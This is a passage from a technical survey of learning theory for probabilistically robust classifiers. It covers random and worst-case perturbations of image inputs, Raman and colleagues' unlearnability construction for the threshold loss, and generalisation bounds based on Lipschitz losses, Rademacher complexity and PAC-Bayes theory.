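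Experiments find a gap between random and worst-case perturbations, but it is smaller than a flat boundary would produce. Sutton and colleagues also trained small networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart. For the median pair, random perturbations ten times as long as the smallest harmful one found caused at least one error on 41% of the vulnerable test images. If the boundary were flat and the search had found the nearest error, their bound would allow this for about one image in 5,000. Either the boundaries curve towards the images, or the search missed nearer errors, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two.

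### From the error rate to the nearest error

So far we have started from the boundary's position and asked how often noise crosses it. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) instead started from how often noise causes errors and asked how close the errors must be.

They add Gaussian noise of scale σ to an input, meaning an independent normal number with standard deviation σ for each pixel value. Let p be the probability that the noisy input causes an error. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s, implies that if p is below one half, then at least half of the noisy points lie within a distance

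−σΦ⁻¹(p)

of an error. (Φ⁻¹(p) is negative for such p, so the distance is positive.) With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.01, the distance is 0.23. In 3,072 dimensions, the noise itself has a length of about 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.5. An error rate of 1% under noise of length 5.5 thus forces half of the noisy points to lie within 0.23 of an error.

The ratio of 0.23 to 5.5 is 0.042, the same as for the linear classifier and for the same reason. In any one direction, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1. If the errors fill everything beyond a flat boundary, a 1% error rate puts that boundary 2.33 standard deviations, or 0.23, from the clean input. By symmetry, half of the noisy points are on the boundary's side of the clean input, so they are at most 0.23 from an error. By the isoperimetric inequality, no other error set with the same probability keeps the typical noisy point further from an error, so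 the 0.23 limit holds for any classifier with that error rate.

This theorem applies to typical noisy points, not to the clean input. For example, a classifier might err exactly on the points more than 5.7 away from a clean image. The length of the noise varies slightly around 5.5, so about 1% of noisy copies are misclassified. Half of the noisy copies are within about 0.17 of an error, as the theorem requires. But the clean image is 5.7 away from the nearest error, so the theorem doesn't help an attacker who starts there.

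Ford and colleagues therefore had to measure how close errors are to clean images. For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, they found the noise scale at which each test image had a 1% error rate, then used a gradient-based search to find the nearest error they could. For most images, the distance to this error was close to what a flat boundary predicts. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted. An adversarially trained network for handwritten digits was a clear exception because it resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network but did no better under noise.

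One photograph of a panda illustrates the scatter. With noise of scale 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies a miniature poodle. If the boundary were flat, the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and a search for that label found one at 0.189. A search that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

The inequality also implies that errors can be far from most noisy points only if the error rate p is extremely small. With σ = 0.1, at least half of these points have an error within a distance of 1 unless p is below about 10⁻²³, which is too small for any tester to confirm by sampling. At a tolerance of 1%, an input can count as robust while half of its noisy copies have an error within a distance of 0.23.

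### When the inputs themselves are spread out

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) uses concentration of measure to apply a more general version of this argument to the distribution of inputs, with no added noise. A distribution is concentrated if, for any set that contains at least half of the probability, nearly all the rest lies within a short distance of that set. Normal distributions and uniform distributions on spheres have this property in high dimensions.

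Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of inputs, and any set with at least half of the probability covers more than 99% of inputs once expanded by a distance b. Then more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error. Otherwise, the inputs further than b from every error would make up at least half of the probability, and expanding that set by b would cover more than 99% of inputs. The expanded set would have to include some errors, which is impossible because every error is further than b from the original set. Since more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error, expanding that set by b again shows that more than 99% of inputs lie within 2b of an error.

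For example, suppose an input has 10,000 independent features and a classifier errs on 1% of inputs. An inequality that Mahloujifar and colleagues use implies that an adversary can make the classifier err on at least 99% of inputs by changing at most 304 features in each. They count an error when the classifier's label for an altered input differs from the altered input's own correct label. This matches the definition used here as long as the changes are too small to alter the correct label.

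Whether this applies to photographs depends on how they are distributed, and their pixels are far from independent. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), which made an early version of the argument for points on a sphere, warned that real data looked more complicated, because adversarial training had improved robustness without lowering the test error. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated the concentration of real datasets from samples and found that it was not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. With tighter estimates, *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) concluded that concentration should not be considered the main cause, at least for the image benchmarks tested.

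*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) concludes that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are concentrated, meaning that most of the probability lies in a region of very small volume. This appears to contradict the earlier conclusion only because "concentrated" has a different meaning there. Photographs plausibly fit the small-volume description, since almost all random arrangements of pixels look like static. Such data can leave wide empty spaces between classes, where a boundary can pass without coming near any input. The rule has simple exceptions, such as when 95% of the pictures show dogs. A classifier that always answers "dog" is then quite robust, whatever the distribution.

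### What "rare" and "near" mean

Errors are rare if a draw from μ is unlikely to produce one, and near if a short perturbation reaches one. Nearness depends on where the perturbation starts, which is the clean input for the linear classifier, a noisy copy in Ford and colleagues' theorem, and a random test input in Mahloujifar and colleagues' theorem.

Changing μ can make random draws hit errors far more often without moving the nearest error. For example, the image that lies 0.042ε from a flat boundary fails on 1% of uniform draws from the ball. If the adversary instead fixes a μ that moves inputs only along the line perpendicular to the boundary, by a uniform amount between −ε and ε, the classifier fails on 48% of draws. A searching adversary succeeds every time in both cases, because the nearest error is still 0.042ε away.

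## Can a learner always keep sampled failure below a threshold?

When the boundary is flat and the noise is known, one can write down a classifier that resists random perturbations. A learner usually has to find such a classifier in its hypothesis class from a limited number of examples.

Proper learners cannot always keep failure below a threshold against a searching adversary. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that this can happen even when the VC dimension is at most 1 and some member of the class has a worst-case loss of zero. Their improper learner succeeds on every class of finite VC dimension.

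Raman and colleagues proved that proper learning can also fail when the adversary only samples perturbations. For every tolerance ρ in [0, 1), they constructed a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn under the threshold loss. In their construction, the adversary samples from an ordinary distribution μ, which is uniform over a ball.

### Errors at isolated points

The worst-case construction starts with m inputs that all have the correct label +1 and whose perturbation sets do not overlap. For each subset of these inputs, the class contains one hypothesis that outputs −1 at a single point in the perturbation set of each input in the subset, and +1 everywhere else. No two hypotheses output −1 at the same point.

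A searching adversary finds these points, so each hypothesis fails on exactly the inputs in its own subset. With 20 inputs there are over a million subsets, and every pattern of success and failure occurs. The VC dimension is still at most 1, because every hypothesis gives the same label to two points that belong to the same hypothesis, and none labels both points −1 if they belong to different hypotheses.

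Montasser and colleagues connect this to experiments in which classifiers had a much larger gap between training error and test error under adversarial perturbations than without them. In their class, such a gap can persist at any sample size. But the class is contrived, so the theorem does not show that neural networks have the gap for the same reason.

The same class is easy to learn when μ is uniform over a ball. A random draw hits an isolated point with probability zero, so every hypothesis has a sampled failure probability of 0 on inputs labeled +1 and 1 on inputs labeled −1. All the hypotheses therefore have the same threshold loss, and a learner can pick any of them without seeing any examples.

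### Errors with positive probability

Raman and colleagues replaced the isolated points with regions of positive measure, so that a random perturbation could land in them. A region's measure is the probability that it does. If ρ is 0.1, a region of measure 0.05 has no effect on the threshold loss. Making every region larger than 0.1 fails with five inputs, because each ball would need 16 regions, one for every subset that contains its input, and at most nine of that size fit without overlapping.

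Their solution is to give all the hypotheses some errors in common. Take two inputs, the "centres" c₁ and c₂, both with the correct label +1 and with balls that do not overlap. Each ball contains a shared region of measure exactly 0.10, which every hypothesis labels −1. There are four hypotheses, whose subscripts indicate where they fail:

- h₀₀ makes no other errors.
- h₁₀ also errs on a private region of measure 0.05 around c₁.
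- h₀₁ also errs on a private region of measure 0.05 around c₂.
- h₁₁ also errs on two private regions of measure 0.05, one around each centre.

None of these regions overlap, and none contains a centre. With ρ = 0.1, the results are:

| Hypothesis | Failure probability at c₁ | Failure probability at c₂ | Threshold loss at c₁ | Threshold loss at c₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h₀₀ | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
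| h₁₀ | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| h₀₁ | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0 | 1 |
| h₁₁ | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 | 1 |

All four patterns of loss occur, even though the class has VC dimension 1. All hypotheses agree on the label of any point in a shared region or outside all the regions. Points in private regions behave like the isolated points in the worst-case construction, so no pair of points can receive all four combinations of labels.

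In ordinary learning, the loss on an input depends on the label of one point, so the losses cannot form more patterns than the labels do. The threshold loss instead depends on the measure of the errors in a ball. In this example, all four hypotheses classify both unperturbed centres correctly, so their standard errors are identical.

The construction extends to any number of centres m. Each ball contains 2^(m−1) private regions, and Raman and colleagues let each region have a measure of up to (1 − ρ)/2^m, so together they fill at most half of the space outside the shared region. For two centres and ρ = 0.1, this limit is 0.225, which leaves room for the 0.05 used above. For 20 centres, it is about 0.0000009. A hypothesis then has a failure probability of exactly 0.1 at some centres, where its threshold loss is 0, and at most 0.1000009 at the others, where its threshold loss is 1.

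This jump is what makes the theorem possible. The shared region brings every hypothesis exactly to the tolerance, where any additional error costs a full unit of loss. If the learner's score were the failure probability itself, these hypotheses would be almost equally good. (Proper learning becomes possible again with a score that has no jump, or if the learner only has to match the best hypothesis at a stricter tolerance.)

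Proper learners still fail when the tolerance is more lenient. At ρ = 0.99, the shared region fills 99% of each ball, so even a hypothesis that counts as robust errs on 99% of draws.

### Why the learner cannot find the right hypothesis

The learner may know G, μ and every hypothesis in the class exactly, so it does not have to estimate any failure probabilities. But it does not know which centres the data come from.

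Suppose there are six centres and the learner receives two examples. Raman and colleagues keep only the hypotheses that fail at exactly two of the six centres, which leaves 15. They discard the hypothesis that fails nowhere, since a learner could always choose it. The data come from four of the centres, all equally likely and labelled +1. Of the 15 hypotheses, only the one that fails at the two unused centres has zero loss.

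Let the two examples be c₁ and c₂. Of the other four centres, two are in use and two are not, and the examples give no hint as to which. A proper learner must nevertheless output a hypothesis that fails at two centres, and it does best to choose two that it has not seen. If all six possible pairs of unused centres are equally likely, there are three outcomes:

- With probability 1/6, both failures are at unused centres and the error is 0.
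- With probability 4/6, one failure is at a centre in use and the error is 1/4.
- With probability 1/6, both failures are at centres in use and the error is 1/2.

The average error is 1/4. If both examples come from the same centre, the learner has even less information, and its average error is at least 0.3.

The general version has 3m centres, hypotheses that fail at m of them, and data from the other 2m. After m examples, at least m of the 2m centres in use are still unseen, as are the m unused ones. So at least half of the unseen centres are in use, and the learner's error, averaged over all choices of the 2m centres, is at least 1/4. Its average error must therefore be at least 1/4 for some choice.

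On that choice, the error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, because otherwise the average would be below 1/4 even if the error were 1 every time it exceeded 1/8. A learner with m examples therefore cannot guarantee an error within 1/8 of the best with 90% confidence, even though the best hypothesis has no error.

### One class for every sample size

So far the class depends on m. A learner with many more than m examples would eventually see all 2m centres in use and could then pick the right hypothesis. To prove that a class is not learnable, we need a single class on which the learner fails at every sample size.

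Raman and colleagues build the final class by combining the hypotheses from infinitely many groups of centres, with three centres in one group, six in another, nine in another and so on. Each group has its own hypotheses, constructed as above. But each hypothesis must also label the points around the centres of every other group, and if it were robust there, the learner could choose it and avoid the problem. They therefore make each hypothesis fail at every centre outside its own group. Around each of those centres, it errs on the shared region and on one additional region of positive measure, which brings its total error there above the tolerance.

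For any learner and any number of examples m, the data can come from the group with 3m centres. Hypotheses from other groups then have a loss of 1 on every input, so the learner gains nothing by choosing them, and the argument above applies to the group's own hypotheses.

The additional regions do not raise the VC dimension. Only a group's own hypotheses label its additional regions +1, so no hypothesis labels points in the additional regions of two different groups both +1. Two points in the additional regions of the same group always receive the same label. For a point in an additional region and a point in a private one, the hypotheses never produce all four combinations of labels.

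### Which classes escape the problem

The theorem shows that some class is unlearnable, but many familiar classes, such as linear classifiers, can be learned. Under uniform noise in a Euclidean ball, a linear classifier's threshold loss is 0 exactly when the input is on the correct side of the boundary and at least v_ρ away from it, where v_ρ is the distance calculated earlier. The inputs with a loss of 1 therefore also lie on one side of a flat boundary, shifted by v_ρ. With d numbers in each input, the VC dimension of the losses is at most d + 2, compared with d + 1 for the classifiers. Empirical risk minimisation can learn this class at any tolerance, and also under the worst-case loss.

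Any class of finite VC dimension escapes if the perturbation set G is finite. Raman and colleagues proved that when G contains K perturbations, empirical risk minimisation on the threshold loss needs a number of examples of order

(VC · ln K + ln(1/δ))/ε²,

where VC is the VC dimension of the class.

The proof counts the patterns of losses that the class can produce on a sample of n examples. The sample has at most nK perturbed copies, and their labels determine all n losses. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension d can label nK points in at most about (nK)^d ways. This grows much more slowly with n than 2^n, the number of possible loss patterns, so some patterns must be missing when the sample is large enough. The VC dimension of the losses is therefore at most of order d · ln K, which is finite. The same argument works against a searching adversary, because the labels of the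 perturbed copies also determine the worst-case loss.

There are 121 ways to shift an image by up to five whole pixels. With these shifts, a class of VC dimension 1 can produce at most 1,332 of the 2,048 possible loss patterns on 11 examples. The construction with private regions already fails with eight centres, because it needs at least one shift for each private region. That would take 128 shifts around each centre, more than the 121 available.

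This bound is much less useful for perturbations that change each pixel separately. G is finite because digital images have a finite number of brightness levels. But if a perturbation can change each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by up to eight levels in either direction, K is 17 to the power 3,072 and ln K is about 8,700. Even with VC dimension 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 870,000 examples before any constant factor, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. The actual number needed may be far smaller, but this theorem does not guarantee it.

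### When sampling needs fewer examples than search

An earlier result by Robey and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite. They showed that for any constant ρ₀ between 0 and 1/2, there is a hypothesis class that a learner can learn from a constant number of examples, as in ordinary learning, at every tolerance ρ between ρ₀ and 1 − ρ₀. At ρ = 0, which they treat as the worst case, the class needs on the order of log₂(1/ρ₀) examples. The noise must be able to reach every part of the perturbation set and give probability zero to any set without volume.

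Removing the shared regions from the construction above shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose every hypothesis predicts −1 on less than a share ρ₀ of the ball around each centre. Its failure probability is then below ρ₀ if the correct label is +1 and above 1 − ρ₀ if it is −1. For any tolerance between these values, all the hypotheses have the same threshold loss at the centres, so a learner can pick any of them. At ρ = 0, every private region counts towards the loss, and the learner again has to work out which centres are in use. About 1/ρ₀ regions of measure just under ρ₀ fit into a ball, and m centres require 2^(m−1) of them, so m can be about log₂(1/ρ₀).

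These two results are compatible because each is about the existence of some class. Robey and colleagues proved that for each ρ₀ there is a class, depending on ρ₀, on which sampling is easier than search. The later theorem shows that for each ρ there is another class that no proper learner can learn. In the example without shared regions, every hypothesis has a sampled failure rate well away from the tolerance, whereas in the unlearnable class the rates are right at it.

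In their introduction, Robey and colleagues write that probabilistically robust learning has the same sample complexity as ordinary empirical risk minimisation. This is true of the classes in their proposition but not of all classes. They also call the saving exponential, though log₂(1/ρ₀) is only about 7 for ρ₀ = 0.01 and about 20 for ρ₀ = 10⁻⁶. The contrast is larger for classes that no proper learner can learn against an adversary that searches for the worst perturbation. The class with isolated errors is one of these, and it requires no examples under uniform noise.

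### Can an improper learner do better?

An improper learner can solve the six-centre problem by outputting the majority vote of any three different hypotheses. Their private regions do not overlap, so at most one of the three is wrong at any point outside the shared regions. The vote therefore errs only on the shared regions, so its failure probability is exactly 0.10 at every centre and its threshold loss is zero. This vote is identical to the hypothesis that exceeds the threshold at no centre, which Raman and colleagues had removed from the class.

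Voting also works in general against a searching adversary. The improper learner from 2019 was complicated to run and sometimes needed a number of examples exponential in the VC dimension. In *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, Montasser (2026) reduced this to a number proportional to the VC dimension. If some hypothesis has a worst-case loss of zero, order (VC + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are enough. His learner draws many random samples from the training data, finds a hypothesis with the lowest worst-case loss on each, and takes a majority vote.

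Each of these hypotheses may fail on some perturbation of many new inputs, but hypotheses trained on different samples tend to fail on different perturbations. For most new inputs, only a small share of the hypotheses is wrong on any one perturbation, so the vote is right on every perturbation.

The remaining difficulty is the number of training runs, which depends on the dual VC dimension. This is the largest number of hypotheses in the class whose answers can form every possible pattern as the input varies. For linear classifiers it is about the same as the VC dimension d, but for some classes it is as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, or 2,047 when d = 10. Montasser proved that if a learner can use the class only through such training runs, it sometimes needs at least that many, even with unlimited examples.

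It still appears to be unknown whether improper learners succeed on every class of finite VC dimension under the threshold loss when ρ is above 0. Raman and colleagues listed improper learning as an open direction in December 2022, and Montasser's theorem covers only the worst-case loss.

The voting argument does not carry over directly, because a vote among robust classifiers may not be robust. Suppose three disjoint regions around an input each have measure 0.05. Each of three classifiers errs on a different pair of these regions, so each has a failure probability of 0.10 and a threshold loss of 0 at ρ = 0.1. Two of the classifiers are wrong at every point in the three regions, so the majority vote has a failure probability of 0.15 and a threshold loss of 1. This cannot happen under the worst-case loss, because if every classifier is right on all perturbations of an input, so is their vote.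 When ρ is above 0, the classifiers may err on different perturbations, and the vote can fail with a probability of up to 2ρ.

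## Which scores can be learned by minimising training error?

Proper learners can fail under the threshold loss because an arbitrarily small rise in the failure probability p can move the loss from 0 to 1. Raman and colleagues proved that they succeed if the loss is an L-Lipschitz function of the robust margin, 1 − 2p. This means that any change in the margin changes the loss by at most L times as much. For a class of finite VC dimension, empirical risk minimisation on such a loss then comes within ε of the lowest average loss in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ, from a number of examples of order

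(VC · L² · ln(L/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε².

This is their Theorem 6. It holds for every perturbation set G and every distribution μ, and the formula depends on neither. (Their Lemma 5, on which the theorem rests, has ln(L/δ) in its statement, apparently a misprint, since its proof gives ln(L/ε).)

### Fitting random signs

A flexible class may contain a hypothesis that does well on the training examples by luck. Rademacher complexity measures this risk. Toss a fair coin for each of n examples to give it a sign σ, either +1 or −1, and find the function f in the class with the highest value of

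(1/n) · Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ).

The complexity is the average of this highest value over all possible coin tosses. It is 0 for a class with a single function, since the function can't be chosen to match the signs. It is 1 for a class of classifiers that can label the sample in every possible way.

The fever rules fall in between. With two patients at different temperatures, some rule matches both signs unless the cooler patient gets +1 and the warmer one −1. In that case the best rule matches one sign and scores 0, so the complexity is 3/4. The complexity falls to 0.15 with 100 patients and to 0.016 with 10,000. For any class of VC dimension d, the complexity is at most of order √(d · ln(n/d)/n).

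By a standard theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss on the training set differs from the true average loss by at most twice the complexity of the losses plus a term of order √(ln(1/δ)/n), for every hypothesis at once. Suppose this difference is at most ε/2, and let h be the hypothesis with the lowest training loss and h* the one with the lowest true loss. The true loss of h is at most ε/2 above its training loss. The training loss of h is no higher than that of h*, which is at most ε/2 above the true loss of h*. The true loss of h is therefore at most ε above that of h*.

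### The proof

The remaining step is to bound the complexity of the losses. Raman and colleagues first remove the Lipschitz function, using Ledoux and Talagrand's result that applying an L-Lipschitz function to every member of a class multiplies its complexity by at most L. This leaves the margins, y·E[h(g(x))]. The label y also drops out, because a random sign multiplied by a fixed +1 or −1 is still a random sign.

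For given coin tosses, the quantity to bound is now

max over h of E_g[(1/n) · Σ σᵢ h(g(xᵢ))].

Here a single hypothesis has to fit the signs as well as possible on average over all the perturbations. Choosing a separate hypothesis for each perturbation could only improve the fit, so this quantity is at most

E_g[max over h of (1/n) · Σ σᵢ h(g(xᵢ))].

Once g is fixed, g(x₁), …, g(xₙ) are n points, and the inner maximum, averaged over coin tosses, is the ordinary Rademacher complexity of the class on those points. The bound of order √(d · ln(n/d)/n) holds for any n points, so it holds for every g and therefore for the average over g. Multiplying by L and solving for n gives the formula in the theorem. The formula does not depend on the size of G because the proof handles one perturbation at a time.

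*A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2019) contains a related result for training on transformed copies of the data. Averaging the loss over the transformations lowers its Rademacher complexity, which tightens the bound on the error.

Moving the average outside the maximum does not work against a searching adversary, who picks a different perturbation for each example. The worst shift for one image may be harmless for the next, so no single g reproduces the losses on the whole sample. The class with isolated errors shows how much the complexity under a fixed g can differ from the complexity of the worst-case losses. For any fixed g, at most one hypothesis labels each perturbed point −1, so the class can barely fit random signs. But its worst-case losses form every pattern of 0s and 1s, so for any signs, some hypothesis has a loss of 1 on exactly the examples whose sign is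 +1. The complexity of these losses is therefore 1/2. Such a class exists for every sample size.

### The price of a steep score

The average failure probability has L = 1/2, since p = (1 − margin)/2, and the ramp loss has L = 1/(2ρ). The factor L² in the bound is therefore 1/ρ² times as large for the ramp as for the average, which is 100 times at ρ = 0.1 and 10,000 times at ρ = 0.01. The logarithmic factor increases the ratio a little further. The table gives the first term of the bound, VC · L² · ln(L/ε)/ε², for a class of VC dimension 1 and ε = 0.1, omitting constant factors.

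| Score | L | First term of the bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average failure probability | 0.5 | 40 |
| Ramp loss, ρ = 0.1 | 5 | 9,800 |
| Ramp loss, ρ = 0.01 | 50 | 1.6 million |
| Tilted loss, t = 10 | 1,101 | 1.1 billion |
| Threshold loss | none | none |

The bound for the tilted loss is large because the loss rises very steeply just above p = 0, with a slope of (eᵗ − 1)/t. These are upper bounds, and a learner may need far fewer examples. For the ramp, the construction with private regions shows only that the number of examples must grow at least like log(1/ρ), because only about 1/ρ regions large enough to matter fit in a ball.

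The threshold loss is also a function of the margin, but it has a jump, so no finite L works for it. Replacing the jump with a line that rises over a width w in p gives L = 1/(2w), so the bound grows without limit as w approaches zero.

Minimising the ramp loss does not avoid this problem. In the class that no proper learner can learn at ρ = 0.1, every hypothesis has a failure probability of at least 0.1 at every centre, so its ramp loss at the same ρ is 1. Empirical risk minimisation can therefore return any hypothesis and still satisfy Theorem 6, including one with a positive threshold loss on the data, even though another hypothesis has a threshold loss of zero.

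### How many perturbations to draw

The theorem assumes the learner can compute the margin of each training example exactly. If G is continuous, the learner usually has to estimate the margin from a finite number of draws.

To minimise the average failure probability, a learner needs only one random perturbation per training example. Each perturbed example is a labelled example from the noisy distribution, and the average failure probability is the ordinary error on that distribution. Minimising training error on these examples is therefore standard supervised learning, with the usual sample complexity.

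The ramp loss needs more than one draw. With a single draw, the estimate of p is either 0 or 1, and the ramp loss computed from it has the same value. The average of this loss over draws is p, so the learner would be minimising the average failure probability instead of the ramp loss.

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) studies a related score, in which the adversary picks the worst of k distributions for each input and then samples from it. The paper proves that proper learning works for every class of finite VC dimension if the learner takes order (1/ε²) · ln(1/ε) draws from each distribution for each training example. At ε = 0.1 this is about 230 draws, ignoring constant factors. One draw is not enough here, because the learner has to estimate which distribution is worst for each example.

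### When noise simplifies the class

A finite VC dimension is sufficient under these scores but not necessary. Raman and colleagues show this in Theorem 7 with real numbers as inputs and the functions sign(sin(ωx)) as hypotheses, one for each real ω. Some choice of ω fits any pattern of labels on any number of suitably placed points. The VC dimension is therefore infinite, and no learner can learn this class without perturbations.

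Now let the adversary multiply x by a random factor c, uniform between −1 and 1. Since sin(−cωx) = −sin(cωx), the factors c and −c give opposite labels, which cancel in the average. The average label is therefore 0 unless x or ω is 0, in which case it is 1 (counting sign(0) as +1). Averaging reduces the infinite class to two functions. One is the constant 1, which comes from ω = 0, and the other is 1 at x = 0 and 0 everywhere else. A learner can choose between them with order (L² + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples.

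But the resulting classifier is useless. An average label of 0 means a failure probability of 1/2, so every hypothesis with ω ≠ 0 does no better than a coin toss on any input except 0. The hypothesis with ω = 0 always answers +1. PAC learning only requires the learner to come close to the best hypothesis in the class, which is easy here because the hypotheses are nearly indistinguishable.

Noise can also make a class easier to learn. Suppose each fever rule may have any finite number of exceptions, readings at which it gives the opposite answer. These rules can label any finite set of readings in every way, so their VC dimension is infinite. If the adversary adds uniform noise to the reading, the noisy reading is an exception with probability zero. Each rule then has the same margins as it would without exceptions, and the class is as easy to learn as the class of rules without exceptions.

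Raman and colleagues compare this effect to the intuition in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, by Chapelle, Weston and colleagues. Vicinal risk minimisation replaces each training point with a distribution over its neighbourhood and minimises the average loss over these distributions. If the neighbourhood distribution is μ and the loss is 0–1, the method minimises the average failure probability on the training set. But its purpose is different, since it uses the noise to reduce error on new, unperturbed inputs. Zhang, Hsieh and Tao (2018) later derived generalisation bounds for the method.

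### Guarantees for neural networks

A modern network has millions of weights and usually a VC dimension at least that large, so Theorem 6 guarantees little for a dataset of 50,000 images. Other bounds replace the VC dimension with a quantity that may be smaller.

Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, study the "statistically robust risk", which is the average of any chosen loss over both inputs and perturbations. With the 0–1 loss, it is the average failure probability. They estimate it from C random perturbations of each of N training inputs, and prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk exceeds the estimate by at most

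2cγ · R + 3c · √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)).

Here c is the largest possible loss, γ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of the network's output, and R is the Rademacher complexity of the networks on the perturbed training inputs. The bound holds even for C = 1. With c = 1, N = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.018, so the guarantee depends mainly on R.

Wang and colleagues use an upper bound on R from earlier work that grows with the logarithm of the width of the widest layer. The corresponding complexity for a searching adversary has a lower bound that grows with the square root of the input dimension. They acknowledge that high complexity does not prove that a trained network will do worse on new data. Their theorem also does not cover either loss used in their main experiments. They train with cross-entropy, which has no upper limit, and test with the 0–1 loss, which is not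 a Lipschitz function of the network's output.

They trained a large residual network on CIFAR-10 in several ways and measured its accuracy on training and test images. Both kinds of perturbation in the table have a radius of 0.157, and the search for the worst perturbation is a seven-step gradient-based attack.

| Training method | No perturbation (train / test) | Random noise (train / test) | Search (train / test) |
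| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 98.7% / 92.9% | 94.9% / 89.4% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Noise | 98.0% / 92.2% | 98.1% / 92.4% | 0.2% / 0.2% |
| Adversarial | 96.3% / 88.1% | 96.3% / 88.1% | 67.3% / 40.1% |

After noise training, accuracy under noise is 5.7 points lower on test images than on training images, almost the same as the 5.8-point gap for ordinary training without perturbations. The gap for adversarial training under search is 27.2 points. A small gap does not mean that a network is robust, since the ordinary network has no gap under search because it gets every image in both sets wrong.

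*PRBench* finds that the gap under random noise also depends on the training method. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise of radius 0.03, it is 4.8 points after noise training, 6.2 after ordinary training and 11.4 after standard adversarial training. (These gaps must include misclassified images, although the benchmark's definition excludes them. On correctly classified test images, the adversarially trained network already scores 99.6%, which leaves room for a gap of at most 0.4 points.)

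*PRBench* explains the difference through algorithmic stability, which is how little the trained network changes when one training example is replaced. For adversarial training, the bound includes a term that does not shrink as the dataset grows, because a small change in the weights can switch the worst perturbation to a completely different one. The bound for noise training has no such term. The theory assumes that the network's output and gradients change smoothly with its weights and inputs. The bound for adversarial training is also too loose to settle the comparison, because the extra term remains even when the perturbation radius is zero and adversarial training is the same as ordinary training.

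### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes theory gives guarantees for a weighted vote among many classifiers. The learner fixes a prior set of weights P before seeing the data used for the bound, then chooses new weights Q. The bound depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which measures how far Q is from P, and not on the VC dimension.

Viallard, Vidot and colleagues (2021), in *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*, applied this to sampled perturbations in problems with two classes. Let r be the average failure probability of a voter chosen at random according to Q, and r̂ its estimate from m training examples with n perturbations each. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every choice of Q,

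r ≤ r̂ + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln((m + 1)/δ))/(2m)).

The vote's average failure probability is at most 2r, because the vote can be wrong only when voters with at least half of the total weight are wrong. If r̂ is 2%, m is 5,000, δ is 0.05 and the divergence is 10, then r is at most 6.6% and the vote fails on at most 13.3% of draws.

The number of perturbations n does not appear in the bound because perturbations of the same image are not independent, so the proof does not count them as extra examples. The distribution of perturbations may vary with the input and its label, which is more general than using a single μ, but it must not depend on the final weights Q.

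Viallard and colleagues tested a tighter version of this bound on votes among decision trees trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. They used about 7,000 images to train the trees and the prior, and another 5,000 to learn the final weights and compute the bound. To perturb a test image, they ran a gradient-based attack on the prior vote, then added a little uniform noise to the result. The attack thus set the centre of the perturbation distribution, but it did not use the final weights.

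With no defence, the vote failed on 26.3% of perturbed test images, and the bound guaranteed a failure rate of at most 57.7%. Training on uniform noise reduced these figures to 15.1% and 35.5%. Training on the same kind of perturbation used in testing reduced them to 2.1% and 6.5%. These guarantees are for a small two-class problem, but they are low enough to be informative. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) extends the approach to votes among deep networks under random input noise, with a bound that depends mainly on the size of the networks' weights.

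## What can be promised when the learner is compared with a stricter standard?

Replacing the threshold with a Lipschitz score makes proper learning possible. Raman and colleagues also found a way to keep the threshold by changing what the learner is compared with. The learner's output still counts as robust on an input if its failure probability is at most ρ, but it only has to match the best classifier in the class at a stricter tolerance ρ* < ρ.

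Suppose ρ is 0.2, ρ* is 0.1, and the best classifier at the stricter level has a failure probability above 10% on 3% of inputs. The learner must then output a classifier whose failure probability is above 20% on at most 3% of inputs, plus the usual ε. Under the original rule, the learner would be compared with the best classifier at the 20% level, which might exceed that level on only 1% of inputs. The new task is easier because an input with a 15% failure probability counts against the comparison classifier but not against the learner's.

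### A well-behaved loss in the middle

The proof uses a result that Raman and colleagues call "sandwich uniform convergence" (their Lemma 8). It applies to any three losses between 0 and 1 for which, on every hypothesis and input, the lenient loss is no higher than the middle loss and the middle loss is no higher than the strict one. The learner minimises the strict loss on the training data and is evaluated by the lenient loss on new inputs.

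Only the middle loss needs a training average that is within ε/2 of its true average for all hypotheses at once, given enough examples. Lipschitz losses meet this condition. Let h be the learner's output and h* the hypothesis with the lowest true strict loss. Then, with high probability, each quantity in the table is at most the one below it.

| Quantity | Why it is at most the next one |
| --- | --- |
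| True lenient loss of h | The lenient loss never exceeds the middle loss |
| True middle loss of h | The middle loss is well behaved |
| Training middle loss of h, plus ε/2 | The middle loss never exceeds the strict loss |
| Training strict loss of h, plus ε/2 | h has the lowest strict loss on the training data |
| Training strict loss of h*, plus ε/2 | h* does not depend on the training data |
| True strict loss of h*, plus ε | |

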